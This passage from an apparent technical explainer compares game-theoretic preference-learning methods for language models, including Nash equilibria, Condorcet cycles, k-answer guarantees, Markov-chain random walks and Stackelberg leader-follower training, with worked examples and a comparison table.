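Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle among three answers. If one group becomes slightly smaller than the others, the highest-scoring answer changes abruptly, but the equilibrium weights change only slightly. However, the equilibrium can also jump when a small change turns a cycle into a ranking, as the example by Balduzzi and colleagues shows. Reward-based training normally includes a penalty for diverging from the reference model, which also smooths the change between answers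 with nearly equal scores.

An equilibrium does not protect minorities when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of users prefer X to Y and 49% prefer Y to X, the equilibrium without a penalty is to answer X every time. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models for leaving half the population unsatisfied in a nearly identical situation, but their own method would also leave the 49% unsatisfied.

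### Random answers and several answers

A lottery can also seem a poor way to answer a question. In the example, 29% of users would receive B, although A beats B 90% of the time. Language models normally sample their answers, so some randomness is already present. But a developer who wants consistent answers might prefer C, whose worst result is the least bad.

When the cycle comes from a disagreement between groups, the model could offer several answers and let users choose. The rankings of Ann, Ben and Cara form Condorcet's paradox. Each has a one-in-three chance of seeing their favourite if the model shows them one answer from the equilibrium mixture, but they all get their favourite if it shows them all three.

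In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a model that writes k answers and lets each user pick the best. The aim is for the user to like at least one of the k answers as much as any single rival answer. Cai and Zheng prove that the best general guarantee is to meet this aim with probability k/(k + 1), which is 80% for four answers.

Drawing k answers from the ordinary equilibrium may not come close to this. In the 51% example, the model would write X every time, so however many answers it wrote, it would satisfy only 51% of users when the rival answer is Y. If it chose X or Y by a coin flip for each answer, two answers would satisfy at least 87% of users against either rival.

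Cai and Zheng reach the best guarantee with a game for k + 1 players. Each player writes one answer and wins if a user strictly prefers it to all the others. If all players use the same strategy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can win more often by changing strategy, so the other k answers satisfy the user at least k/(k + 1) of the time. Finding this equilibrium is harder than in the two-player game, and there is no general proof that self-play converges to it with more than two players.

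### Limits on the policies a game can produce

A developer might want the model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. If 60% of users prefer X to Y, the model would write X 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable transformation of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

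The theorem covers games without a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With such a penalty, an exact match is possible in special cases. Koriyama and Liang show that if the payoffs are Bradley-Terry log-odds and the penalty has weight 1, the solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its score. If the reference model gives X and Y equal probability, the trained model then writes X exactly 60% of the time. Real language models do not start with equal probabilities, so this is not a general method.

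Shi and colleagues also show that if there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium selects it even when the preference model is inaccurate, provided that the model predicts the right favourite in every pair. If there is no Condorcet winner, keeping the choice inside the Smith set also requires the model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1. GPM and HRC guarantee this, but a network that takes both answers as a joint input does not.

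### Markov chains and leader-follower games

Koriyama and Liang propose replacing the game with a random walk. From the current answer x, the walk moves to answer y with probability proportional to

reference probability of y × exp(preference for y over x).

The walk therefore tends to move to answers that beat the current one, and each answer's final probability is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. If preference is measured in log-odds and the reference probabilities are equal, the walk in the example moves from A to C 68% of the time, from B to A 84% and from C to B 51%.

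The table compares the result with other methods that use log-odds. The first three start from the same reference, and the first two have a penalty of weight 1. The last column gives the win rate of the single option that does best against each mixture. All figures are rounded.

| Method | A | B | C | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds as a score | 48% | 17% | 35% | C, 58% |
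| Equilibrium with a penalty | 37% | 19% | 45% | C, 55% |
| Markov chain | 36% | 24% | 40% | C, 55% |
| Equilibrium without a penalty | 12% | 25% | 64% | B, 52% |

Koriyama and Liang prove that the Markov chain and the penalised equilibrium agree closely when preferences are nearly additive, and that both match reward-based training when preferences are exactly additive. They also find that, for nearly additive preferences, two steps of either method capture most of the effect of the cyclic part. The example suggests that the size of the penalty can matter more than the choice between the two methods.

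Leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games, change the order of play. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* describes a 2026 method, Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, in which one model answers first and a second model sees that answer before giving its own. In the example, the follower would answer A with C, B with A and C with B. The leader's best choice is C, which wins 40% of the time. Randomising no longer helps the leader, because the follower sees the leader's answer before responding.

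This gives the leader a definite answer, but a lower guarantee than the 50% available when both players choose at once. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* proves that such a game has a unique solution with an explicit formula when there are penalties on both players. It uses the game for a different purpose, training the two models to find pairs of answers on which several preference models disagree, so that people can label those pairs.
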